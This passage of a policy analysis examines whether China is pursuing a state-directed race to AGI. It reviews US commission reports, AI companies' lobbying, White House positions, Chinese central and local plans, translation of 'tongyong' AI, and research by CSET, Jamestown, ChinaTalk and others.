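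The new report connects the Chinese state to AI most directly through the military. *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commission found China was trying to evade export controls to get chips for its "intelligentization drive," the effort to build AI into warfare. The commission also found that Chinese companies were using Nvidia chips remotely in data centers in places such as Malaysia. These claims are more specific than Helberg's, but they concern military uses of AI and access to chips, and neither shows a national push for AGI.

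The commission's recommendations changed accordingly. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language summary, describes two recommendations on AI. Chinese open-weight models would need an independent security assessment and a time-limited authorization before Americans could use them in critical infrastructure, in national security work or with sensitive personal data. Companies exporting advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sales did not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needed. The summary does not mention an AGI program, although Kuiken had by then become the commission's vice chair and Schriver its chair.

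The commission still judged China to be well behind in computing power. Stan quotes its finding that the gap was "substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls on advanced chips." If that is right, the United States already had a way to protect its lead without a Manhattan Project, and the commission's own evidence seems to weaken the fifth premise of the race argument, that only a race or a megaproject can protect that lead.

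## How AI companies and the White House have used the claim

In 2017, seven years before the commission asked for an American Manhattan Project, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project." According to *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026), which summarizes a New Yorker investigation, when the officials asked for evidence, he said he had heard things. Transformer adds that he said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace. The intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a program, and one official concluded that the story "was just being used as a sales pitch." Both accounts rely on the same New Yorker article, published nine years after the event, so they count as one source.

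Altman may have heard a garbled account of China's national AI plan and its AI megaproject, which both date from 2017. But the plan was public, and the megaproject was small and scattered, as described earlier.

In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a 15-member body created by Congress, made a broader claim. Its *Final Report* said that China "is organized, resourced, and determined to win this contest." A chapter of the report, *Winning the Technology Competition*, contrasted America's lack of urgency with "China's state directed AI progress." These passages present China as coordinated as well as ambitious, but the contest they describe is over AI in general and related technologies. The executive summary never mentions AGI. It also gives no evidence that China is organized, though summaries seldom include such evidence and the full report ran to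 about 750 pages.

The commissioners asked Congress to double federal spending on non-military AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. They also wanted a technology council under the vice president and a chip industry at least two generations ahead of China's. NSCAI's *Chair and vice chair letter* called for "whole-of-nation action," which sounds much like the Chinese slogan. The commissioners seem to have noticed the resemblance, because they denied in *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* that they wanted "a state-directed economy, a five-year plan," or a Chinese-style merger of civilian and military industry.

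Several of the commissioners came from companies that stood to sell the government what it would need. Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021) lists Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andy Jassy of Amazon as members, and Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, as chair. According to Transformer, the commission recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial suppliers. In 2025, Schmidt argued against a Manhattan Project for AGI, even though alarm about China could be used to justify one.

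### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Altman and the NSCAI described a Chinese effort already under way, while Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose argument is the most complete, described one that had not yet begun. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, and that June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set up and secure a national program, credits him with bringing the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence into the mainstream. The USCC made its recommendation five months after the essays appeared.

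In *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists doing decades of military research in a few years. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's technological lead in the Gulf War of 1991. The coalition, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31. If AI begins to improve itself quickly, he argues, a lead of months might be enough. He thinks such a lead could even overcome nuclear deterrence, for example by making it possible to locate every submarine.

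Aschenbrenner grants that China was well behind in 2024, with models at best comparable to those of second-tier American labs. But he says China could still compete if it were to "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms."

On building, he argues that chips would not hold China back for long. Chinese factories could already match the generation of manufacturing process used for Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip from a few years earlier, and he estimates that Huawei's version delivered a half to a third as much performance for the money. He thinks China could afford the difference. Fabricating the logic chip accounts for less than 5 percent of the price of an Nvidia processor, and processors account for 50 to 60 percent of the cost of a data center. By those figures, fabrication is at most 3 percent of a data center's cost, and tripling it would add about 6 percent. Electricity is the harder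 problem, since he expects the largest data centers to need 100 gigawatts, but China has the advantage there. It added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has altogether. He concedes that nobody knew how many advanced chips China could produce. This is a large gap in the argument, because China would need enough chips as well as affordable ones.

Aschenbrenner distinguishes two targets of theft, the weights of a finished model, which are only a large file, and what he calls algorithmic secrets, the methods that let a laboratory get more out of the same computing power. He expects the American lead in these methods to be worth as much as a data center 10 or even 100 times larger, and he thinks someone could pass on the essentials in a one-hour call. Critics reply that stolen methods are useless without the experience to apply them. Aschenbrenner answers that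 Chinese engineers already have that experience from training large models. His worst case is the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself, because China could then start its own cycle of AI self-improvement from the point the Americans had reached.

In *Lock down the labs*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner supports his case about the threat with an FBI director's statement that China's hacking operation is bigger than those of all other major nations combined, and with the arrest of a Chinese national over AI code stolen from Google. He also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen as saying that China was "getting nightly downloads" of all American AI research. The Google case shows that theft happens, but Andreessen's claim was only an assumption. A year later, War on the Rocks (2025), a national security publication, still said only that Chinese intelligence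 services were "very likely" targeting American AI laboratories. Aschenbrenner predicted that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but it is hard to say whether he was right, because a successful theft may leave no public trace.

The last step in Aschenbrenner's argument is that China's leaders will come to take AGI seriously. He writes that the Communist Party "probably isn't fully AGI-pilled yet," meaning that its leaders don't yet believe AGI is close and will matter more than anything else. He expects that to change when AI starts to automate software engineering, companies reach valuations of $10 trillion, and trillion-dollar data centers are built. He compares dismissing China before then to dismissing Google in late 2022, when ChatGPT had just appeared and Google had not yet made AI its priority. He admits that the Party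 might prove incompetent or stifle AI with regulation, but he wouldn't count on it, and he wants the United States to plan for "a full-throated Chinese AGI effort."

This step has the least support. Aschenbrenner expects the same events to convince Beijing because he expects them to convince Washington, and he cites no Chinese document or official. Google's reaction was also easier to predict, since the company competed with OpenAI and stood to lose customers. A ruling party could want something different from the same technology. Nearly all the alarming events he lists would most likely happen in America first, so his forecast is partly about how China will react to the United States.

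Leopold Aschenbrenner first asks for security, and he says that only the government can provide enough of it. In *IV. The Project*, a later chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts a government AGI program by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He calls this a prediction rather than a recommendation, but he also calls it the only sane option. Two of his reasons have little to do with China. He doesn't want a chief executive to control the most powerful weapon in the world, and he doubts that competing start-ups would slow down when safety required it. He argues that a lead of two years, unlike one of two months, would leave time to be careful. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a share of the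 peaceful benefits in return for accepting limits on the technology.

Kannegieter (2024) objected that Aschenbrenner's claim of imminent AGI rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner also had money at stake. He launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Transformer puts the fund at more than $1.5 billion, invested mainly in energy, chips and data centers, which he had urged the country to build.

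### What the companies asked for

On January 21, 2025, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post. Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which sells training data and testing to AI developers and the military. The advertisement read, "Dear President Trump, America must win the AI war" (Albergotti, 2025, *Scale AI CEO to Trump*). It directed readers to a letter that warned of China's growing AI abilities and proposed a five-point plan that included more federal investment in AI and new priorities for the money.

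Wang had earlier told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The figure means little unless one knows what it counts, since American companies alone were spending far more than Chinese ones. In the letter, Wang asked for federal testing standards and a review of existing rules, and offered Scale, his data company, as "a partner to you and the Administration." That April, The Japan Times reported, he asked Congress for a "national AI data reserve," more power for data centers and protection from a patchwork of state laws.

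In OpenAI's March 2025 submission on the administration's planned AI Action Plan, Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that American AI was approaching AGI "with a Chinese Communist Party (CCP) determined to overtake us by 2030." Beijing's published goal is to lead the world in AI by that date, but it does not mention AGI. Lehane's sentence therefore makes OpenAI's target and the Chinese government's look the same. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) includes an excerpt from the submission and argues that the story of an AGI race is "powerful, yet misleading."

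Lehane also called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled." As evidence of control, he pointed to Chinese laws that require companies to hand over user data. Those laws give the state power over DeepSeek, but they don't show that the state sets the company's research goals. He cited no evidence of subsidies, and DeepSeek's funding at the time came from its parent hedge fund.

His list of China's four "strategic advantages" is odder, because two of them are complaints about Western law. One advantage is that an authoritarian state can "quickly marshal resources," and another is the Belt and Road, China's program of building infrastructure abroad. The other two are the AI laws that American states were passing and the copyright laws of democratic countries. Objections to those laws would be just as strong or weak if China had no AI policy.

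OpenAI asked for protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. By its count, state legislators had introduced 781 AI bills that year. Fortune (2025) noted the change in Altman, who had often begged for regulation. OpenAI also wanted the right to train on copyrighted work, saying that without it "the race for AI is effectively over." It asked for government commitments to buy computing power, faster security clearances, and priority orders for turbines and transformers under the Defense Production Act, a milder use of the same powers that the USCC had proposed for AI. It did not ask for a Manhattan Project. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China and found that OpenAI invoked the country in every proposal.

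Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, relies much less on a portrayal of the Chinese state. Amadori and colleagues quote his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, in which he writes that companies in democracies "must have better models than those in China if we want to prevail." In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that a group of democracies advance quickly while denying their rivals advanced chips. The group would then offer authoritarian countries the economic benefits of AI in exchange for becoming more democratic, and those that refused would face a superior military. He hoped for an "eternal 1991," a lasting version of the West's position after the Soviet Union fell.

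In these passages Amodei is worried about what an authoritarian government could do with powerful AI, whoever built it. His argument assumes that Chinese developers could reach AGI with enough chips, but it doesn't require Beijing to be running an AGI program. Evidence that the Chinese sector is fragmented therefore does little to rebut it. The argument does depend on the premise that a lead can last, which Anthropic has also used to court investors. Amadori and colleagues cite a pitch in which the company predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up."

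### Two ideas of winning inside the White House

According to Transformer, senior officials under President Biden came to believe that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly and that the first country to build it would dominate the rest. On that view, the obvious policy was to keep advanced chips out of China, and the administration tightened export controls. The Trump administration also saw AI as a race with China but drew different policy conclusions. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said DeepSeek's success proved Trump was right to cancel Biden's executive order on AI, because the order had "hamstrung" American companies without regard to whether China would do the same.

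The White House opened its AI Action Plan of July 2025 by declaring that the United States was in a race for "global dominance." At the launch, Sacks called the consequences of losing "unthinkable" (Fortune, 2025). But the plan's case for racing, as described earlier, is about whose technology the world will use, not about AGI. The administration promised lighter regulation and more government buying of AI, especially by the Pentagon. It also said in the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) that federal AI money should not go to states with "burdensome" AI rules, but that it would not interfere with "prudent laws." This was less protection than OpenAI had requested, but in a follow-up submission that October, OpenAI (2025) said it was pleased with how the plan treated AI as a national interest.

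Officials in the administration disagree about AGI itself. White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction, "harmful and now effectively ..." Sacks defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's." By contrast, Jacob Helberg said as a member of the USCC that China was racing toward AGI. He made the remark before becoming an under secretary of state, so it shows only what he believed when he joined the administration.

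The disagreement matters most for chips. Every advanced chip sold to China is dangerous if AGI is near and decisive. But if winning means having the most users, refusing to sell gives Chinese companies a reason to make their own chips. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American hardware. Both sides can tell the public that America must beat China. In spring 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was closer to Sacks's view, writing that the "real threat to AI safety" was another country setting the global standard. Around the same time, The Wall Street Journal reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

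### Who gains from the story, and who gains from its opposite

Companies have cited competition with China to argue against regulation since at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave the United States behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the firm, assumed that China was already downloading all of America's AI research every night. If he was right, letting American laboratories move faster would not have helped them stay ahead.

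The AI industry then used the same message in elections. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates). It raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority." Meta started two super PACs and funded the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that ran advertisements about the race with China.

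Palantir, which sells data and AI software to armed forces, and Scale both pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China, and both stood to win contracts if it did. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Over roughly that period, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale won one worth $249 million. The timing is consistent with the companies' warnings having helped them win contracts, but also with the Pentagon having reached its own view of China and bought what it thought it needed.

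Most of these facts come from Transformer, which discloses its own interests. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation focused on global catastrophic risks and backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The foundation also funds the center that employs the article's author. People who want AI companies regulated have a reason to discredit the argument most often used against regulation. But the foundation also has close links to Anthropic, and it funded CSET and the research institute RAND, which Transformer lists among the groups that shaped the Biden administration's thinking about China. It has therefore helped fund both the spread and the criticism of the race argument, so it is hard to say which way its funding would bias the article.

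NonZero Newsletter suggested testing whether lobbying drives the alarm about China by checking whether the companies that talk most about China also lobby hardest. This is a reasonable first check, but a company that sincerely feared China would also lobby hard. A better test is whether a company stops raising the threat when taking it seriously would cost the company money. Meta paid for advertisements about the race, while the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Meta, resisted tighter controls on selling chips to China. This is suggestive at most, because a trade group doesn't speak for every member on every question.

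None of this refutes the claim about China, since a company can profit from saying something true. Other companies profit from saying the opposite. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips in China, has called export controls "misguided" and says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world." Selling to China is much easier to defend if the country is focused on factories and phone apps than if it is racing for a decisive weapon. Chinese AI companies have a similar interest. OpenAI asked Washington to organize international bans on Huawei's chips and to keep Chinese models that violate privacy or create security risks out of allied data centers. A company facing such bans would want foreign buyers to see it as an ordinary private business.

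Every side has interests at stake, so statements that go against the speaker's own interests deserve more weight. Lehane, while asking for federal help, told Fox Business in *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan* that he believed the United States was winning on talent and chips, and that China's authoritarian system had helped it mainly with energy. Aschenbrenner, whose fund would gain if Washington became alarmed, said the Chinese Communist Party did not yet fully believe in AGI.

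## Does the Chinese state aim at AGI?

Aschenbrenner cited no Chinese document for his view that the Communist Party did not yet fully believe in AGI, though he could have checked it against many public ones. Beijing publishes most of its technology plans because provincial officials, banks and companies rely on them to learn what it wants. Specialists who have read these plans closely disagree about premise 1 of the race argument, that the Chinese state aims at AGI.

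### The wording of the central plans

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. Besides the goal of world leadership in AI by 2030, the plan set financial targets for that year: a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan and related industries worth 10 trillion yuan. China could meet these targets with face recognition and factory software, without building AGI. Xinhua, the state news agency, put the core industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, which already exceeds the first target.

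The 2017 plan included AGI as a research topic. The Jamestown Foundation quotes a line about "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" and another about AI with "strong generalization capabilities." The second line is weak evidence of an AGI goal, because generalization in machine learning means doing well on new data, which a good spam filter can do. The first line is better evidence, but it concerns theory and includes no target date for building such a system.

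The party's top leaders first used the term in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. According to ChinaTalk, the Politburo, the group of about two dozen people who lead the party, stressed the "development of artificial general intelligence" and an "innovation ecosystem" around it. The wording is not in dispute, but people disagree about what the Politburo meant by it.

At the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI, Xi asked for advances in "basic theory, methods, and tools" and for hardware and software under Chinese control. Jamestown considers this "a tacit endorsement of AGI as an attainable horizon," which means that Xi did not endorse it explicitly. In Jamestown's translation, Xi also urged his colleagues to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage." The Chinese phrase behind "seize the decisive opportunity," *zhanling xianji*, refers to getting in early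 and has no word for "decisive." An American reader could easily conclude from the translation that Xi agrees with premise 4, that whoever leads at the frontier gains a decisive advantage.

Four months later the State Council published its "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Jamestown concludes that the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark." The term "applied AGI" is Jamestown's own. The passages it quotes are about AI agents, large models for science and "AI-native enterprises," and none contains the term AGI.

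The newest major plan, the 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026, runs to 2030. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments, Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. The plan refers to AGI in one modest phrase, which Johanna Costigan translates as the "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI." That year's government work report, which sets tasks for the next twelve months, doesn't mention AGI. Costigan infers that Beijing is interested in AGI as a longer-term goal but doesn't consider it pressing enough to include in the one-year plan.

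"Exploration" is a weak word by the standards of these documents. The same plan calls for "extraordinary measures" on semiconductors to break through American export controls, as Chan (2026) told the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Chan denies that Chinese policymakers are trying to reach AGI, but describes their effort to make chips at home as a "Manhattan Project-like program." The plan for chips shows that Beijing is able to announce a crash program.

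In ChinaTalk's debate, the Believer argued that anyone who wanted AGI would want chips first, and pointed to a $47 billion state chip fund. The Skeptic answered that ordinary economic and military concerns could justify the same spending. The two motives are hard to separate, since a country cut off from foreign chips would build its own whether or not its leaders wanted AGI.

### A term with two meanings

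The two meanings of *tongyong rengong zhineng* mentioned earlier come from its first word, *tongyong*, which means general, universal or in common use. *Rengong zhineng* means artificial intelligence. The English term puts "general" directly before "intelligence," which suggests a mind that can take on any task. In Chinese, *tongyong* comes before the whole term for "artificial intelligence," so the phrase can just as naturally mean an AI product with many uses.

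Specialists translate the Chinese term as both "artificial general intelligence" and "general-purpose" AI, sometimes in the same publication. In the DigiChina collection, Paul Triolo writes that the Five-Year Plan aims to "explore" the development of "artificial general intelligence." Costigan insists on "general-purpose" for the same phrase and says it describes what people can use the tool for, while American definitions usually emphasize humanlike intelligence.

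Context sometimes makes the meaning of *tongyong* clear. At a meeting in June 2025, the industry ministry told its units to coordinate "general large models and industry-specific large models." Here *tongyong* clearly means general-purpose, because the ministry is contrasting models like the one behind ChatGPT with models built for industries such as steel. Jamestown nevertheless cites the meeting as a sign that Beijing had written AGI into "the operating system of national industrial strategy."

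The Politburo's 2023 statement is harder to interpret. ChinaTalk's Believer argues that everyone was talking about AGI that spring, so the leaders must at least have discussed human-level AI. The Skeptic points to what the bureaucracy did next. A couple of months later, the party newspaper *People's Daily* ran an article that referred to the meeting and explained *tongyong* AI as systems that can do many tasks, in contrast to specialized AI. The industry ministry then listed "AGI" in a funding round alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects it described included data centers with 1,024 graphics processors, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

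The Skeptic has the stronger argument here, since officials who thought the Politburo had ordered a machine as intelligent as a person probably wouldn't have listed it alongside the metaverse. But the term sometimes does have the more ambitious meaning. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), for example, aims to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of a human being. Its state-supported researchers are working on AGI in the American sense, whatever the Politburo meant.

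### Evidence from Chinese laboratories

CSET's William Hannas, formerly the CIA's senior expert on open-source analysis of China, has made the most detailed case that the Chinese state aims at AGI. In one CSET study, he and several colleagues searched scientific papers published in Chinese and English between 2018 and 2022 for work on technologies that might lead to AGI. Most of the AI papers were about routine applications, but the team also found "a significant body of research" on such technologies, spread across a broad pool of scientists and concentrated around Beijing. Foreign collaborators contributed but were not the main drivers. The team concluded that China's claims to be working toward AGI are "genuine and must be taken seriously."

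Studying published papers has an advantage over reading speeches, because publishing on a subject for years just to bluff would take a lot of work. Nearly all the papers also came out before ChatGPT made the subject fashionable, so they were not written with hindsight. The method's weakness is that papers show what scientists find interesting and can get funded, and a big enough research system will contain serious work on almost anything. The study also uses "AGI" to mean "broadly capable" AI, which is much easier to build than a machine that outperforms people at everything.

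In May 2025 Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and Daniel Chou followed with a study of Wuhan, where two projects are meant to turn the whole city into a training ground. The first, the Chinese Academy of Sciences project with Huawei mentioned earlier, is putting AI into local industry. In the second, Peking University's institute in Wuhan is building a "large-scale social simulator," a virtual society with millions of inhabitants in which officials could test a policy before applying it to real people. The chief scientist is Zhu Songchun, a former professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who also directs BIGAI.

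Zhu's theory of how to reach AGI differs from that of the big American laboratories, whose large language models learn from enormous amounts of existing text. Zhu wants "small data, big tasks," meaning an agent with built-in values that motivate it to explore its surroundings, real or simulated, and learn from what happens. Researchers call this "embodiment." Other groups in China take ideas from neuroscience. CSET's team thinks Americans overlook such work because they judge progress toward AGI by language models and the chips needed to train them.

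The strongest evidence in the Wuhan study is a 2025 funding guide for AGI projects from the National Natural Science Foundation, a central state body that pays for much of China's basic research. The foundation asks for "humanlike cognitive learning frameworks," so "general-purpose software" is not a plausible translation of the guide's term for AGI.

It is less clear that Wuhan is the start of a national program. The CSET paper predicts that Beijing will extend the project if it succeeds, as it has done with other local trials, but officials have reasons unrelated to AGI to want a social simulator. Zhu promoted it for managing megacities and monitoring population flows. The project's computing power is also modest. The center that hosts the Academy's main model in Wuhan had 400 petaflops in September 2024, and two years later Xinhua reported a national total of 2,185 exaflops, more than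 5,000 times as much. A government that had made Wuhan the center of its AI policy would presumably have given it more computing power, although Zhu would reply that his method is meant to need less.

The CSET paper goes further than its evidence when it says that AGI is a goal shared by "the national government" and that this confirms a race with the United States. The note to that sentence cites DeepSeek's description of itself on a model-sharing website and, for more examples of institutions doing AGI research, an earlier study by the same team. Neither source shows what the government has decided.

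### Jamestown's case from local programs

Jamestown also cites local government initiatives. In 2023 Beijing announced measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI," including embodied and brain-inspired systems. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI and co-hosted a contest for more than 300 teams, with subsidies worth millions for some winners who set up locally. Inner Mongolia held a "General Artificial Intelligence Innovation Application Competition" for over 120 companies. In April 2025 Shanghai named five branches of AGI to support. Jamestown reads this as a familiar Chinese sequence in which the central government sets a direction, local governments experiment, and the central government then writes the results into national policy.

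The sequence is real, but these programs may not be experiments in building AGI. ChinaTalk's Skeptic says the details of the local plans emphasize health care, government services, urban management and self-driving cars. Jamestown reports much the same uses in Beijing's measures, but it thinks the applications and the frontier research belong to one project, while the Skeptic thinks the applications are the whole project. A local official who wants central approval has an incentive to put the newest term from a Politburo statement on an existing program, and Inner Mongolia's competition for "general" AI applications seems to be an example.

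Jamestown's argument is strongest against the claim that Beijing is indifferent to AGI, because the State Council, city governments and a national science foundation have all mentioned AGI or funded it, in some cases for years. The argument is weaker as proof of a "top-priority project," because it depends on counting speeches as evidence of AGI ambitions whether or not they mention AGI, and no speech could count against the theory on those terms. For example, Xi called for breakthroughs at AI's frontiers in a 2018 speech, and Jamestown writes that his blueprint "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used."

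### The skeptics

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote the essay in The Wire China that denies China is racing. They say that China's leaders have "yet to make it a national priority or target," and that it is unclear whether those leaders even regard AGI as desirable. What the leaders want from AI, on this account, is a way out of an economic model that depends on cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke favor cooperation with Beijing on AI risks, for which a China that isn't racing makes a much easier partner, so their politics and their reading of the evidence point the same way. (Hannas and colleagues, for their part, end both studies by asking for more American resources to monitor Chinese science.)

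The essay also says that the Chinese policy advisers who doubt that AGI is imminent see today's AI as a promising but probably inadequate step toward it. This fits CSET's findings, since it would explain why state institutes are trying embodiment and brain-inspired methods. CSET takes this variety as a sign of commitment, while The Wire China takes the doubt as a sign that nobody is in a hurry. Both could be right, because a government that expects AGI to need a scientific breakthrough would sensibly fund many approaches on a small scale and wait, rather than concentrate everything on the giant data centers that most Americans picture when they talk about a race.

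Chan's testimony states most bluntly that "the goal of Chinese policymakers is not to achieve AGI." He says they want to use AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, in manufacturing, drug discovery, education and government. He reads the 2017 plan and AI+ as programs for doing this, nearly the opposite of Jamestown's reading.

Chan attributes China's focus on efficiency, adoption and robots partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to a shortage of computing power and capital. The shortage may itself have shaped those priorities, even if officials hold them sincerely. If it explains most of Chinese policy, the policy could shift toward AGI as domestic chips improve. The documents don't show how much each cause matters, but the progress of China's chip program will eventually test this.

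ChinaTalk also quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the commission that oversees the whole-nation system, saying in early 2025 that China "will not blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition." The Believer dismisses this as diplomacy meant to calm the Americans. That is possible, but the same suspicion would apply to boasts. In February 2025 Gao Wen, who had once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in *People's Daily* that AI was moving from "weak" to "strong" and called it a "strategic commanding height in great power competition," claims that benefit the laboratory he leads when readers believe them.

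### What founders want and what officials want

The ambitions of Chinese AI companies need less careful translation. AGI is the stated goal of DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, and ChinaTalk quotes Moonshot's Yang Zhilin calling it "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years." Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, describes research on superintelligence and "superalignment," the problem of keeping AI that is smarter than people under control. Alibaba's Eddie Wu said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. Tang's and Wu's remarks count against the impression, mentioned earlier, that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. Robin Li, the chief executive of Baidu, is among the doubters and has said that the most powerful AI is still "far from AGI."

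Jamestown presents Wu's remark, along with the launch of DeepSeek's R1 model, as a sign that "the Party-state now views general intelligence as both attainable and necessary." But Wu has given a commercial reason for pursuing AGI. He argues that wages make up half of the world's economic output, so AGI would create the world's largest industry. Altman could make the same argument to investors without it being taken as US government policy.

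Within weeks of DeepSeek's breakthrough in 2025, Liang was invited to discuss the draft of that year's government work report with Premier Li Qiang. The final report repeated a line on AI+ from the previous report and promised to promote "the extensive application of large AI models," along with AI-enabled phones and computers. ChinaTalk's Skeptic concludes that if Liang argued for AGI at the meeting, he didn't get what he wanted. We don't know what Liang asked for, so this is only suggestive evidence about the state's aims.

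Companies' views on AGI could still influence the state in another way. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, notes in the DigiChina collection that the new Five-Year Plan promises companies a larger part in decisions about national technology projects. In October 2026 the party's Central Committee and the State Council went further in their *Opinions on Developing New Quality Productive Forces*, a policy document on high-technology growth. It allows officials to make a company's research a national project if the research meets the country's strategic needs, and it encourages capable private firms to lead major national efforts. An AGI project at DeepSeek or Alibaba could in principle qualify. If officials upgraded one, that would be much better evidence that the state aims at AGI than a founder's statements in an interview.

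### Official statements since the summer of 2026

Most of the analyses above are from 2025 or early 2026. AI has changed a great deal since then, but official language has changed much less. In July 2026, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity" and "always under human control" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). He also asked how people should "get along with thinking machines," so he has at least considered that AI may become more than ordinary software. As examples of China's own achievements, he cited AI+, smart home devices and intelligent manufacturing.

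The October *Opinions* contain a section on AI+ but never mention AGI. They also list "future industries" for the state to cultivate, including quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and embodied intelligence. AGI would have fitted easily into that list. The document also invokes the whole-nation system, but for core technologies and manufacturing supply chains.

A week later, on October 16, Premier Li chaired a State Council meeting on AI+. The ministers called AI a "key variable" for the future and said that practical applications should drive technical innovation, according to National Business Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper. An economist who sits on an industry ministry committee told the paper that China should not get absorbed in pure theory and competition over model size. On November 3, the planning commission repeated the phrase about applications as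 its approach for the next five years, and named mining, work at heights and disaster relief as the first areas of application. Xinhua reported this in a monthly survey of world AI news. The survey also covered the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician obtained with the company's Claude model, so the state news agency is telling the Chinese public what frontier American AI can do.

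These statements also cover frontier research. The State Council meeting that Xinhua covered in June called for faster construction of very large computing clusters and support for companies' basic research and "frontier exploration." In August a vice minister of industry promised work on brain-inspired AI and on world models, which are systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change. In September the Chinese Academy of Sciences issued a five-year plan with a chapter on using AI to transform research. According to Science and Technology Daily, it includes "intelligent scientist systems." Of the items listed here, these systems are closest to what American advocates of a race have in mind, since those advocates expect automated research to produce the runaway lead, but the Academy presents them as a tool for science in general. The next day, according to the financial news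 service Yicai, the science minister spoke of seizing the "commanding heights" of technology and named AI together with quantum technology, biotechnology and brain-computer interfaces.

### Facts, definitions and secrets

Part of the dispute comes from differing definitions. CSET's Wuhan study defines AGI as matching or exceeding human skill at most cognitive operations, and asks whether China is working on it. ChinaTalk asks whether policymakers are "AGI-pilled," which it defines as believing that AI able to surpass people in essentially all relevant fields is likely within years and worth investing in on a large scale. A government that patiently funds humanlike AI for the 2040s would be pursuing AGI by CSET's definition but would not be AGI-pilled by ChinaTalk's. Under Jamestown's looser idea of AGI, described earlier, much more would count as pursuing it.

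The specialists disagree on three questions of fact: whether China's leaders think AGI is near, whether the Wuhan project will spread across the country, and whether AGI comes ahead of other uses of money and chips. The last matters most for the race argument. If premise 1 means only that the Chinese state funds AGI research and would welcome the result, it is true, but it is also true of many governments. A race requires the state to want AGI enough to give up other things for it. The central documents are evidence against that, because they mention AGI rarely and in mild terms but use the language of emergency about chips.

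Public documents are a good guide to priorities that require many people to cooperate, because thousands of officials and companies cannot pursue a goal that nobody has told them about. The documents reveal little about what Xi believes in private or what the armed forces are doing, and a small program could proceed without appearing in any plan, as China's work on the atomic bomb did. Budgets and chip allocations would be better evidence of the state's aims than the wording of its documents.

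## Price wars and duplicated effort among Chinese developers

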